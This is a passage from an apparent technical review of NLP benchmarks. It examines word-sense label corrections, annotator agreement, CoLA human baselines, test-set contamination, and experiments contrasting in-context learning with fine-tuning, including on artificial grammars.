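To find the remaining mistakes, Philippov and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in eight configurations and flagged every item for which at least six answers differed from the label. Three professional lexicographers then judged the 363 flagged items independently. They could not see the existing label, although the software highlighted senses identified as plausible by earlier annotation or the models. If at least two lexicographers chose the same sense, it became the label. This changed 211 labels and confirmed 96. The researchers removed the other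 56 items because the lexicographers all disagreed with one another or most of them found that no listed sense fitted.

Some of the old labels were wrong. In a sentence about talks over "the past week", the label defined a week as seven days starting on a Sunday, but all three lexicographers chose "any period of seven consecutive days".

The table shows how the same answers score against each version of the labels. The first three systems are prompted chatbots, and the last two are trained WSD systems.

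| System | Original labels | 2022 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |

SANDWiCH scores 1.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 with the original labels but 10.4 points lower with the newest ones, although both systems' answers are the same. A researcher using the original labels would have concluded that trained systems were still slightly better than chatbots at this task. SANDWiCH's score falls as the labels improve, so part of its original score probably came from reproducing mistakes in the original labels.

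The procedure favoured GPT-5.5. The lexicographers saw only items where it disagreed with the label, so a correction could help it but hardly hurt it, and any mistake it shared with the labels stayed in the test. Claude Fable 5 is a useful check because it came out after the flagging, and it gained almost as much from the 2026 corrections (3.3 points against 3.8). But chatbots tend to make the same mistakes, so this check doesn't remove the bias entirely. The 2022 corrections involved none of these models, and they alone put GPT-5.5 almost 6 points ahead of SANDWiCH.

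The chatbots also choose from a list of senses with definitions, which makes the task easier. A score of 95% shows that they can apply WordNet's distinctions when given the definitions, but it doesn't show that they would divide a word's meanings the same way without them, as WiC requires.

### When experts disagree

The lexicographers often disagreed on the flagged items. All three chose the same WordNet sense only 35.5% of the time. Philippov and colleagues summarise their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far three or more judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

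$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the average proportion of pairs of judges who agree on an item, and $P_e$ is the proportion expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On average, two lexicographers agreed on 54.4% of the items. Chance agreement was about 1.5%, because the calculation pools the senses of hundreds of words. Kappa is therefore (0.544 − 0.015) / (1 − 0.015) = 0.537. A version that accounts for the short list of options on each item gives 0.43.

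This figure applies to items selected because their labels looked doubtful, so agreement on ordinary items is probably much higher. It still limits what we can conclude from scores on hard items. On the 307 flagged items that stayed in the test, the three chatbots scored only 65% to 68%, although they averaged about 95% overall.

Many of the disagreements were about distinctions that rarely matter. WordNet separates "express in words" from "utter aloud", for instance, but a newspaper quotation seldom shows whether the person was speaking or writing. When Philippov and colleagues regraded the lexicographers' choices using a coarser set of senses, kappa rose to 0.740. Merging senses always raises agreement somewhat, so they also merged them at random into groups of the same sizes. Random merging raised kappa by only 0.09 on average, compared with 0.20 for the real groups, so the coarser set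 evidently merges senses that experts confuse.

On the WordNet senses, the chatbots agreed with the lexicographers slightly less than the lexicographers agreed with one another. On the coarser senses there was no detectable difference.

Five of the paper's seven authors work for Glite, a company building a dictionary for learners of English. Glite created the coarser set of senses and needs to label word senses cheaply in large numbers of film and video subtitles. Philippov and colleagues declare this competing interest and repeat the analysis with three public sets of senses. Kappa also rose with those, but only to between 0.575 and 0.683.

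### Encoders trained on a chatbot's labels

Most trained WSD systems learn from SemCor, a collection of English texts in which people labelled 226,036 words with WordNet senses. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel all of it for $866. The new labels differed from the old on 21% of the words and 30% of the verbs.

They then retrained three systems from 2020 and 2021, changing only the labels. They also built a new encoder, Glite LENS, with 298 million weights. The table gives accuracy on the standard test with its original labels and with the 2022 labels.

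| System | Original test labels, trained on human labels | Original test labels, trained on GPT-5.5's labels | 2022 test labels, trained on human labels | 2022 test labels, trained on GPT-5.5's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7% | 81.1% | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| ESCHER | 79.6% | 82.4% | 79.3% | 84.8% |
| ConSeC | 81.6% | 84.1% | 82.3% | 87.6% |
| Glite LENS | 80.8% | 83.6% | 82.1% | 87.4% |

Every system did better with GPT-5.5's labels, even when people had written the test labels. If the systems had learned only GPT-5.5's labeling quirks, their agreement with human annotators should have fallen.

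The improvement came from less common senses. WordNet generally lists a word's most frequent sense first, and SemCor's annotators had apparently chosen that sense too often, a habit the older systems learned. Accuracy rose by 12 to 18 points when the correct answer was a later sense and fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points when it was the first.

This comparison gives the best estimate of how much of a gap the labels can explain. On the 2022 labels, GPT-5.5 scored about 9.5 points higher than ConSeC trained on human labels, and about 4 points higher than ConSeC trained on GPT-5.5's labels. Better training labels therefore closed more than half of the gap between a prompted chatbot and a trained system. The rest could reflect the chatbot's size, its broader knowledge or mistakes in its labelling.

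Glite LENS takes little compute to run because it splits the work between two encoders. One turns the word in its sentence into a vector, and the other does the same for each dictionary definition. The system picks the definition whose vector best matches the word's. The definitions never change, so it has to process them only once.

On the 2026 labels it scored 90.5%, about 5 points below GPT-5.5. That score may overstate its accuracy, because GPT-5.5 wrote its training labels and also chose which test labels to review. Labeling a million words with it costs about $0.13 in graphics card rental, compared with $10,700 at list price for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. The comparison is approximate because the two prices are of different kinds.

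This arrangement combines prompting and fine-tuning. The chatbot reads the definitions and writes the labels once, and the encoder then applies what it has learned to any amount of text. Preply's grammar system works in much the same way, with GPT-5.4 writing or revising most of the labels. Small jobs still involve a choice between the two methods, and a chatbot's higher accuracy may be worth its price there. But an encoder's need for hundreds of labels is less of an obstacle when a chatbot can write them for a few dollars.

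If a chatbot consistently mislabels a category, an encoder trained on thousands of its labels will learn the same mistake. A test set labelled by the same chatbot won't reveal the problem, so someone still has to check a sample of the labels by hand.

### Native speakers and CoLA

CoLA's labels come from individual linguists, so Warstadt and colleagues checked them against other speakers. Five linguistics PhD students, all native speakers of English, judged 200 of the sentences. On average, they agreed with 86.1% of the labels, with an MCC of 69.7. Later studies use this average as the "human score" when evaluating models. The students' majority vote matched slightly more of the labels (87%), with an MCC of 71.3.

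About 13% of the labels contradict what most of the students thought. Warstadt and colleagues attribute one or two percentage points of this to errors in converting the publications from PDF files, which sometimes changed a sentence or lost the asterisk that marks it as unacceptable. They attribute the rest to differences in dialect and to missing context, since an example that makes sense within a linguist's argument can sound odd alone.

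The students agreed with one another more than with the labels. Each matched the majority on 93% of sentences, with an average MCC of 85.2, though counting each student's own vote in the majority raises both figures. So native speakers share judgments that CoLA's labels don't reflect.

A model that always agreed with the students' majority would score about 71. The best English encoder in Xing and colleagues' comparison scored 72.5 on in-domain sentences, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 73.8 without any examples. The students' figure is based on only 200 sentences, so neither model is clearly above it. But at this level, further gains may reflect closer agreement with particular linguists rather than better judgment of English.

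Agreement of this kind would also help explain why the encoder beat GPT-4o only on sentences from the publications it had trained on. But the encoder may instead have learned the constructions covered in those publications. CoLA can't separate these explanations because each publication tends to have its own topics.

### Test sentences in the training data

A prompted model may also have learned the annotators' conventions, or even the answers, during training. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes input contamination, where the training data contains only the test sentences, from input-and-label contamination, where it also contains the answers. The second is much more serious because a model can score well by recalling the answers.

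In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) searched for test items in C4, a large collection of web pages used for pretraining. They found exact matches for 14.4% of CoLA's test sentences, about 15% of the first sentences and 14% of the second in MNLI, 6% and 11% in RTE, and under 3% in MRPC. The search did not look for labels, so these matches are input contamination. Many are probably coincidences, because CoLA's sentences are short and some could appear on any web page.

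Elazar and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, searched four pretraining collections for 82 datasets using a stricter test. They counted an item only if all its parts, such as both sentences of a WiC item, appeared in the same document. They found 15 of the datasets in meaningful quantity, including WiC and RTE. WiC's test items turned up in two of the collections, RedPajama and The Pile. They left out datasets with a single input, such as CoLA.

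Searches like these can miss an important source of labels. A model trained on the publications CoLA draws from could have learned the labels from the asterisks there, without encountering CoLA itself. WiC has the same problem, because its source dictionaries group their example sentences by sense. Zhou and colleagues built new pairs to reduce the risk of memorisation, but the example phrases in their fine set still come from WordNet.

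CoLA's official test labels are private, which gives some protection. But its training and development labels are public, and the ChatGPT studies by Hu and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues both used development sentences.

### Labels in instruction tuning

Developers can also train a chatbot on labels openly, as part of teaching it to follow instructions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) introduced FLAN, a decoder with 137 billion weights trained on many labelled datasets rewritten as instructions. Its developers grouped the datasets by type of task and left out one group at a time for testing. FLAN had therefore not trained on any entailment dataset when they tested it on entailment, but its training included the entailment group, which contains RTE, when they tested it on other types of task.

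A company that sells a chatbot has no such reason to leave a group out. If it trains on the whole collection, the chatbot's "zero-shot" score on RTE is the score of a fine-tuned model. *SOLAR 10.7B* (2023) describes removing certain tasks by name from training data derived from FLAN to avoid this, but outsiders can't check whether other companies do the same.

Leaving only the test items out of a chatbot's training data may not be enough. In experiments with GPT-2 Large on summarisation and question answering, *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) found that training on other data from the same source often helped as much as training on the test data itself. If the same holds for CoLA, a chatbot whose training included the 8,551 public examples has much of the advantage of a fine-tuned encoder, even if it never trained on a test sentence.

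### How much contamination could add

When the training data is available, researchers can remove suspicious test items and score the model again. Brown and colleagues did this for GPT-3, flagging any item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. They had meant to delete such overlaps before training, but a bug left some in. For a quarter of the benchmarks, the method flagged more than half of the items. Yet most scores hardly changed without the flagged items, and the largest drops the paper discusses were about 3 points. Many flagged items were false alarms, or passages that had appeared without their answers.

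A simple calculation gives the limits. Suppose that a model has memorised the answers to a proportion $c$ of the test and would otherwise have an accuracy of $a$. Its measured accuracy is then

$$a + c\,(1 - a)$$

If the model had memorised the labels for the 14.4% of CoLA sentences that Dodge and colleagues found, an accuracy of 85% would rise by 0.144 × 0.15, or about 2 points, and an MCC of 63 would rise to about 68. Several gaps between encoders and chatbots on CoLA are no larger than this. On a harder test with an accuracy of 70%, memorising half the answers would add 15 points.

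These are worst cases for the stated amounts of leakage. Nobody outside the companies knows the real amounts for current chatbots, so researchers without the training data have to look for indirect signs. Philippov and colleagues point out that a model which had memorised the published WSD labels should do worse when those labels change. Instead, when they replaced the 2022 labels with their own, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had reviewed only items where GPT-5.5 disagreed with the published label, and so would have missed any wrong labels it had memorised. Claude Fable 5 gained 177 and lost 17, which is better evidence because its answers were not used to choose the items.

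The risk has grown since GPT-3. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) reports that larger models memorise more, and that people quickly copy new tests to other websites, so developers can't reliably keep them out of training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that contamination worsened sharply within a month and now affects base models, which have had only pretraining. Recent encoders also train on web text, so their training data may also include the test sentences, but they are less likely to have had extra training on collections of labelled tasks.

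The surest way to avoid testing a model on sentences it has already seen is to write new ones after its training has ended, or to use an artificial language that no model has encountered. Someone still has to label the new sentences, however. A linguist can have three colleagues judge each sentence independently and publish all three answers, which at least shows whether a chatbot's "errors" occur on sentences where people agree or on those where they disagree.

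## Do examples in a prompt teach a pattern or point to one already learned?

A single example greatly improved ChatGPT's score on CoLA, probably by clarifying the task. The effect of 500 or 2,000 examples is harder to explain this way, because that many examples contain enough information to teach a model something new.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call the two possibilities task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the prompt and then relies on what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, it picks up a new rule from the way the examples pair sentences with labels. If a model could only recognise tasks, its answer $y$ for a test sentence $x$ would satisfy

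$$p(y \mid x, (x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_k, y_k)) = p(y \mid x, \{x_1, \dots, x_k\}, \{y_1, \dots, y_k\})$$

The right-hand side includes the example sentences and the labels but not their pairing, so shuffling the labels would make no difference.

For linguists, the answer affects what a few-shot score shows about learning grammar from text alone. If few-shot prompts work by recognition, a good CoLA score reflects grammar the model acquired in pretraining (assuming the pretraining text didn't include the labels). If they work by learning, part of the score comes from the examples, as it does in fine-tuning, so the score is weaker evidence about pretraining. But it would show that a model can learn a linguistic pattern from a few sentences without changing its weights.

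### One CoLA prompt with three sets of labels

Researchers separate the two by tampering with the labels. Here is a prompt made of CoLA sentences, with the lion sentence as the test item:

| Sentence | True labels | Random labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can sing. | Yes | No | No |
| Many evidence was provided. | No | No | Yes |
| The gardener planted roses in the garden. | Yes | Yes | No |
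| Surprised me that you came early. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Usually, any lion is majestic. | ? | ? | ? |

Suppose the model learned enough about "any" in pretraining to reject the lion sentence. If it only recognises tasks, it should answer "No" in all three columns, since they contain the same sentences and the same two labels. If it only learns from the pairs, it should answer "No" with the true labels and "Yes" with the flipped ones, where "Yes" marks the bad sentences. With the random labels, it would have no rule to learn and could give either answer.

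The same reasoning applies to a whole test. If a model has an MCC of 63 when the examples in its prompt are labeled correctly, reversing all of its answers would change the score to −63.

| | True labels | Random labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition only | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Learning only | 63 | 0 | −63 |

A fourth version of the prompt replaces "Yes" and "No" with words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar". A model that only recognizes the task can't determine which word means "acceptable", so it should score about 0, while a model that learns from the pairs should still score 63.

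These figures are only an illustration. The researchers who ran such tests used sentiment, topic, paraphrase and entailment tasks, not acceptability.

### Random labels in 2022

Early evidence favoured the view that examples point to a pattern the model has already learned. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced every label with a random one. Across 26 datasets, this usually lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. Scores fell by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks, and the models still did much better than with no examples.

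Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example sentences with text from an unrelated source lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models chose between labels in the usual way. The examples seemed to help mostly by showing what the inputs looked like and which answers were possible.

A theoretical argument also suggests that examples point to a pattern already learned. Pretraining text contains many tasks mixed together, and a prompt may only have to indicate one of them. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that a model can learn such tasks efficiently from a prompt, and that this involves identifying the task more than learning it.

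A small calculation shows why a model needs so few examples to identify a task. Suppose a prompt is equally likely to be about grammar or sentiment, and each example is 1.8 times as probable if the task is grammar. After eight examples, the odds are $1.8^8$, or about 110 to 1, in favour of grammar, so a ninth barely raises the probability. Scores in Min and colleagues' experiments also hardly rose after eight examples, whereas a fine-tuned model usually keeps improving with more.

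Their evidence was narrower than it seemed, however. They counted six models as 12 by scoring each in two ways. Only GPT-3 had more than 13 billion weights, and they tested it on just six of the datasets. The labels also sometimes mattered. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong.

### Flipped labels and larger models

A year later, several groups found that larger models do use the labels. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels of all the examples in a prompt, with 16 examples per label. Accuracy for text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, averaged over six tasks. A model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would have scored 9.7%. If text-davinci-002 followed them on a proportion $f$ of the items and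 gave its normal answer on the rest, then

$$0.903\,(1 - f) + 0.097\,f = 0.225$$

and $f$ is about 0.84. That is much closer to the learning prediction than to the recognition one.

Smaller models mostly kept giving their usual answers despite the flipped labels. The original GPT-3 was in between, falling to chance but no further. Wei and colleagues found a similar effect of size with "foo" and "bar" as labels. On RTE, Google's PaLM stayed near chance with 8 or 62 billion weights but scored well above chance with 540 billion.

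Training on instructions made PaLM better at learning what "foo" and "bar" meant, but also more likely to keep to the ordinary meanings of labels. When every label was flipped, the instruction-trained versions' accuracy against the original labels never fell below chance, whereas plain PaLM's fell to 31%. A chatbot may therefore learn a new category more easily under a new name than under a familiar one. A linguist who wants "acceptable" to mean something unusual might get better results with a label such as "type A".

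Pan and colleagues measured recognition and learning separately in GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models of different sizes, using 16 datasets. They used random labels to isolate recognition, and arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols to isolate learning. They changed the pairing of numbers and labels from prompt to prompt because even "0" had a negative association in the models.

Recognition hardly depended on model size. With eight randomly labelled examples, a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights already scored about 10 points above chance, and neither larger models nor more examples added much. Learning, by contrast, improved with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with the real ones. Learning improved more slowly on entailment than on sentiment, so the models probably relied more on pretraining for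 entailment, the harder task. Acceptability may well resemble entailment in this respect.

These results explain why Min and colleagues found so little effect, since they mainly tested small models with 16 examples. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, add that accuracy can miss the effect of random labels, because a model can become much less sure of an answer without changing it. They measured the probability the model gave to the correct label. Random labels lowered that probability on all nine tasks for the largest LLaMA 2, which has 70 billion weights. The typical drop was about a fifth on RTE and more than half on news topics, but only 4% on the paraphrase set MRPC.

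They also tested a task that no model could have recognised in full. Two of them collected private messages they had sent each other, and LLaMA 2 had to identify who had written each one. It did significantly better than chance and improved with more examples. It may have learned from pretraining that people have writing styles, but it could only have learned these two people's styles from the prompt.

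Learning from a prompt still differed from ordinary training. When the labels contradicted what a model had learned in pretraining, its performance levelled off before it had fully adopted the new rule, no matter how many examples the prompt contained. Examples near the end of the prompt also had more influence than earlier ones.

### A mixture of both

Small open models still resist flipped labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights on prompts with up to eight examples. The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B on five of his eight tasks. For the two entailment tasks, which have three labels, he replaced each label with the next in a cycle.

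| Task | No examples | Eight true labels | Eight flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 69.2% | 64.6% | 44.7% |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 60.9% | 77.6% | 58.9% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 60.2% | 74.8% | 53.9% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |

The QQP result comes closest to pure recognition of a pattern already learned. Eight examples, all with wrong labels, raised accuracy by 31 points. Without examples, the model was probably calling almost every pair of questions a paraphrase, since its accuracy of 40.6% was close to the 37% of pairs that are paraphrases. Even wrongly labelled examples evidently stopped it from doing this.

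On sentiment, the model followed the flipped labels about half the time, so it neither recognized the familiar task nor successfully learned the new one. Krishna Kumar reports an "override rate" of exactly zero and concludes that these models cannot override the meanings of labels. But the rate had to be zero, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible. The accuracy figures support the weaker conclusion that eight examples confuse a model of this size without teaching it a new rule.

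Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the two processes inside Llama 3 8B and several other models. They examined attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that carry information from one token to another. Some heads mainly raised the probability of all the labels in the prompt, while others raised the probability of the right label relative to the wrong ones. Switching off the top 3% of the first kind cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Switching off the top 3% of the second kind cut that share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%.

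Recognition and learning are therefore partly separate in these models, though "recognition" here means only identifying which answers are allowed. A head might favour the right label because of the examples or because of what the model learned in pretraining, and Yang and colleagues count both as learning.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models with stronger competition are worse at in-context learning. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a small Transformer that had no familiar tasks to recognise, because it was trained only to classify from examples in its input. Shuffling the labels cut its accuracy from 78.3% to 49.6%, which is chance. So a Transformer can learn from pairs of inputs and labels when it has no alternative,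 but a pretrained chatbot asked to judge English can nearly always recognise a familiar task instead.

### Sentences that change the next judgment

A prompt can influence a grammatical judgment without any labels. Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022), in *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, placed up to 1,000 tokens of text in front of minimal pairs from BLiMP and SyntaxGym. Both sentences of a pair got the same context $c$, and a model passed if it still gave the acceptable sentence $s$ a higher probability than the unacceptable one $s'$:

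$$\log P(s \mid c) > \log P(s' \mid c)$$

A matching context for the pair "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" would consist of other sentences that test subject-verb agreement, either all correct or all wrong. The models were GPT-2 and five sizes of OPT.

Passages from Wikipedia barely changed accuracy, whatever their length. Acceptable sentences that involved the same rule of grammar as the test sentences raised it by up to 20 points. Unacceptable sentences that broke that rule lowered the accuracy of OPT-6.7B, the largest model, by more than 70 points, so that it preferred the wrong sentence most of the time. Unacceptable sentences that broke other rules lowered its accuracy by at most 20 points. Shared words and simple similarities in sentence structure did not explain the difference.

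These models had clearly learned the rules in pretraining, since they did well without the context. But general recognition, such as noticing that the text is full of mistakes, can't explain why the particular rule mattered so much. The models picked up which rule the context was breaking and applied that to new sentences. This could be described as learning a new rule or as recognising a writer who always makes the same mistake, and the experiment provides no way to choose between the two descriptions.

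In the earlier account of string probability, an error makes a sentence less probable by a constant factor. If that factor is normally 100, the context has to make this kind of error more than 100 times likelier relative to the correct form before the model assigns the wrong sentence a higher probability. Repeating one mistake for several hundred tokens was apparently enough to do this.

Researchers who measure string probabilities should therefore start each pair with an empty context. A few-shot prompt for CoLA has to contain some unacceptable sentences, but these break many different rules and are labeled "No". Sinha and colleagues did not test whether the label cancels the effect.

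### Rules that no human language has

A better way to separate learning from recognition is to give a model a rule that can't have appeared in its pretraining data. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) compares two kinds of rule. Hierarchical rules depend on how words group into phrases, as the rules of every human language do. Linear rules depend on counting words, and many linguists hold that no human language could have them.

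Their hierarchical grammars in English were plain statements, statements with a subordinate clause, and passives. To make a bad sentence, they swapped the last two words, so "a woman reads a chapter" became "a woman reads chapter a". One linear grammar put "doesn't" in fifth position, as in "a woman reads a doesn't chapter". Another reversed the whole sentence, and a third put a question word in fifth position. They built similar sets in Italian and Japanese.

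Each prompt had an instruction and ten example sentences, five good and five bad, followed by a new sentence to judge. The instruction described the sentences as following or breaking a grammar rule, without giving the rule. The model's verdict was "Yes" or "No", whichever it gave the higher probability.

The researchers also replaced the English vocabulary with made-up words, as in "a wug ungos the snorfle", to check whether the models depended on familiar words. The table shows average accuracy over the three grammars of each kind, first for all six models and then for the largest, Llama 3.1 70B. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

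| Vocabulary | Hierarchical, six models | Linear, six models | Hierarchical, Llama 3.1 70B | Linear, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84% | 63% | 97% | 68% |
| Italian | 76% | 58% | 83% | 61% |
| Japanese | 76% | 70% | 92% | 87% |
| Made-up words | 66% | 57% | 73% | 61% |

In English, Llama 3.1 70B judged the hierarchical grammars almost perfectly but learned little about the linear ones from ten examples. The most telling comparison is between plain statements and reversed sentences. A plain statement in these grammars is good if it ends in a noun and bad if it ends in "a" or "the". The rule is the opposite for reversed sentences, so "chapter a reads woman a" is good and "chapter a reads a woman" is bad. A model could judge either set from the last word using an equally simple rule, but Llama 3.1 70B scored 96% on the plain statements and 61% on the reversed ones.

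This seems to match the flipped-label experiments. The examples help when they agree with English but do not easily override it when they conflict with it. The prompt's wording probably made this worse, because it asked whether each sentence was "grammatical", which can reasonably be read as a question about ordinary English.

However, Llama 3.1 70B scored 99% on two of the three Japanese linear rules, which put a negation word or a past-tense marker in a fixed position. In Japanese, the overall difference between the two kinds of grammar wasn't statistically significant. So a model can learn a linear rule from ten examples, but not reliably.

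The made-up words are a weaker control than they first appear. The gap between the two kinds of grammar shrank but didn't vanish, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues infer that the models are sensitive to structure regardless of meaning. The results show that judging these sentences doesn't depend on their meaning. But the test sentences kept "a", "the", "is" and "by", along with some verb endings, so the models could still have recognised familiar English patterns, such as that sentences don't end in "the".

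The researchers then looked for the neurons that most affected the judgments. For each neuron, they estimated how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the neuron's value were replaced with its value for the sentence's good or bad counterpart. They kept the 1% with the largest estimated effects. Any two hierarchical grammars shared many more of these neurons than a hierarchical and a linear grammar did.

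Next they disabled neurons by fixing them at their average values. Disabling the hierarchical neurons lowered accuracy on the English hierarchical grammars significantly more than disabling the linear neurons did, and the same was true with made-up words. The reverse test mostly failed. On the English linear grammars, accuracy did not differ significantly depending on which set they disabled.

Pretraining therefore seems to give these models mechanisms for phrase structure that a prompt can activate, but none as specialised for counting words. This fits the recognition account of English judgments. Two of the six models, Llama 2 7B and the smallest Qwen 2, did not show this selectivity, so it may depend on model size or the amount of training text.

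### Learning an artificial language

Ten examples may be too few for a fair test of learning, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did no fine-tuning. The most thorough comparison of the two methods on a new language is *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, April 2026). They set three conditions for a fair comparison and argue that earlier studies, including the one by Mosbach and colleagues, did not meet at least one of them.

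1. **The task must be exactly specified.** A model shouldn't have to interpret an instruction, and it shouldn't have met the test items before. It should also be clear which test items are in-domain and which are out-of-domain.
2. **Both methods must get equal resources.** They should have the same training and test items, and each should run at its best settings.
3. **The score must mean the same thing for both methods.** Average probability does not, because fine-tuning changes the weights and prompting changes the text before the test item.

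To meet the first condition, they invented languages. A probabilistic grammar generates strings by replacing symbols step by step, choosing among the possible replacements at random. In their main language, made of the digits 1 to 9, the lowest-level rules are:

| Symbol | Replacements, each with probability ½ |
|---|---|
| A10 | 3 1, or 1 2 3 |
| A11 | 6 5, or 6 4 5 |
| A12 | 9 8 7, or 8 7 |

A rule one level up turns A14 into either A11 A10 A12 or A10 A11 A12. Choosing the first option and then the shortest pieces gives 6 5 3 1 8 7. That took four choices, so its probability is 1 in 16. Further rules combine such pieces into a full string of several dozen digits. One of their sample strings needed 23 choices, so its probability is about 1 in 8 million. The test strings are all new, so a model can't do well by memorising strings and has to learn something about the pieces and how they combine.

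The researchers gave 18 models between 1 and 1,024 strings. The models came from six families and had 0.5 to 13 billion weights, and none had been trained to follow instructions. For in-context learning, the researchers put the strings in the prompt one after another, with separators but no instructions. For fine-tuning, they trained the models on the same strings up to 50 times and used the best stage of training. They also tried repeating the strings in the prompt, but this usually made the results worse.

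The test used 1,024 new valid strings and a set of near misses, each made by adding, deleting or replacing one digit. For example, changing 6 5 3 1 8 7 to 6 5 3 2 8 7 breaks the grammar, because a 2 can only come between a 1 and a 3. The score was AUC, which here measures how often a valid string got a higher average probability per token than a near miss.

AUC works better here than it does for English sentences, because strings of digits have no meaning to affect their probability.

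With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. Scores from in-context learning varied much more. The table gives average AUC by model family. Because the two columns cover different numbers of examples, readers can compare families under each method but can't compare the methods with each other.

| Model family | In-context learning, up to 32 examples | Fine-tuning, 1 to 1,024 examples |
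|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Mistral | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Llama 2 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| OPT | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Pythia | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 | 0.59 | 0.88 |

With the same number of examples, fine-tuning beat prompting for most models, and its lead grew as examples were added. Prompting did nearly as well as fine-tuning in Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. A model's size and age did not reliably predict how well it learned from a prompt. Qwen with 0.5 billion weights was in the top group, and the newer Llama 3.1 8B did worse than Llama 2 7B. OPT, the family used in most of Mosbach and colleagues' experiments, was in the middle group.

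All the models that scored well above 0.5 must have learned from the prompt, since there was no familiar language to recognise. But pretraining still mattered. Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar the same and replaced the digits with letters, or with tokens that are very rare in pretraining text. Fine-tuning worked with all of them, while in-context learning results changed considerably and were worst with the rare tokens. Since the strings carried the same information each time, the models' ability to learn a pattern from a prompt must have depended on how well they had learned to represent its symbols.

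The two methods also seem to learn differently. With few examples, the same strings tended to be easy or hard for both, but this correlation generally fell as both got better at the language.

### Out-of-domain results

For their out-of-domain test, Ghosh and colleagues changed one to five rules of the grammar. The first change replaced 1 2 3 with 1 3 2. Prompting and fine-tuning scored about the same, and both did well only on the language with one changed rule.

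The test that produced this tie penalises a model for learning the original grammar, since a model that has learned it perfectly ought to treat 1 3 2 as a mistake. The tie therefore doesn't show that prompting is as good as fine-tuning on unfamiliar sentences of the same language, such as CoLA's out-of-domain sentences, which come from other publications but follow the same English grammar. In the researchers' own comparison on MNLI, with new genres as the out-of-domain test, fine-tuning did better than prompting both in-domain and out-of-domain.

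They attribute the disagreement to flaws in natural test sets, including possible contamination, since one Qwen model did suspiciously well on MNLI. That may be part of it, but the two tests also require different things. Their advice to prefer prompting for out-of-domain languages goes beyond their results, which show a tie.

The third condition is also less of an advance over earlier work than they suggest. Mosbach and colleagues already compared probabilities within one model and one prompt format when they scored a model by whether it gave "Yes" or "No" the higher probability. The first two conditions are the stronger contributions, especially the guarantee that the language was new to every model.

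### What an artificial language leaves out

That guarantee also limits what the study can show about English. A model that judges "Usually, any lion is majestic" has already trained on billions of English sentences, and a prompt helps largely by getting the model to use that knowledge. The model has no such knowledge of an artificial language, so prompting loses its main advantage.

The digit strings also have no meaning. Whether the digit 2 is acceptable depends on its neighbours, whereas the acceptability of "any" depends partly on what the rest of the sentence means. The main grammar, with about 20 rules, is far simpler than English, where linguists have spent decades studying "any" alone. The near misses were made by random edits, so they resemble typing errors more than the subtle contrasts in CoLA.

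The learning problem also differed, because the models got only valid strings, whereas CoLA supplies labels and bad examples. Ghosh and colleagues tested no encoders, no chatbots and no model above 13 billion parameters. They expect larger models to improve under both methods, but Lampinen and colleagues' results with Gemini suggest that a strong chatbot can gain more from a prompt than these small models do.

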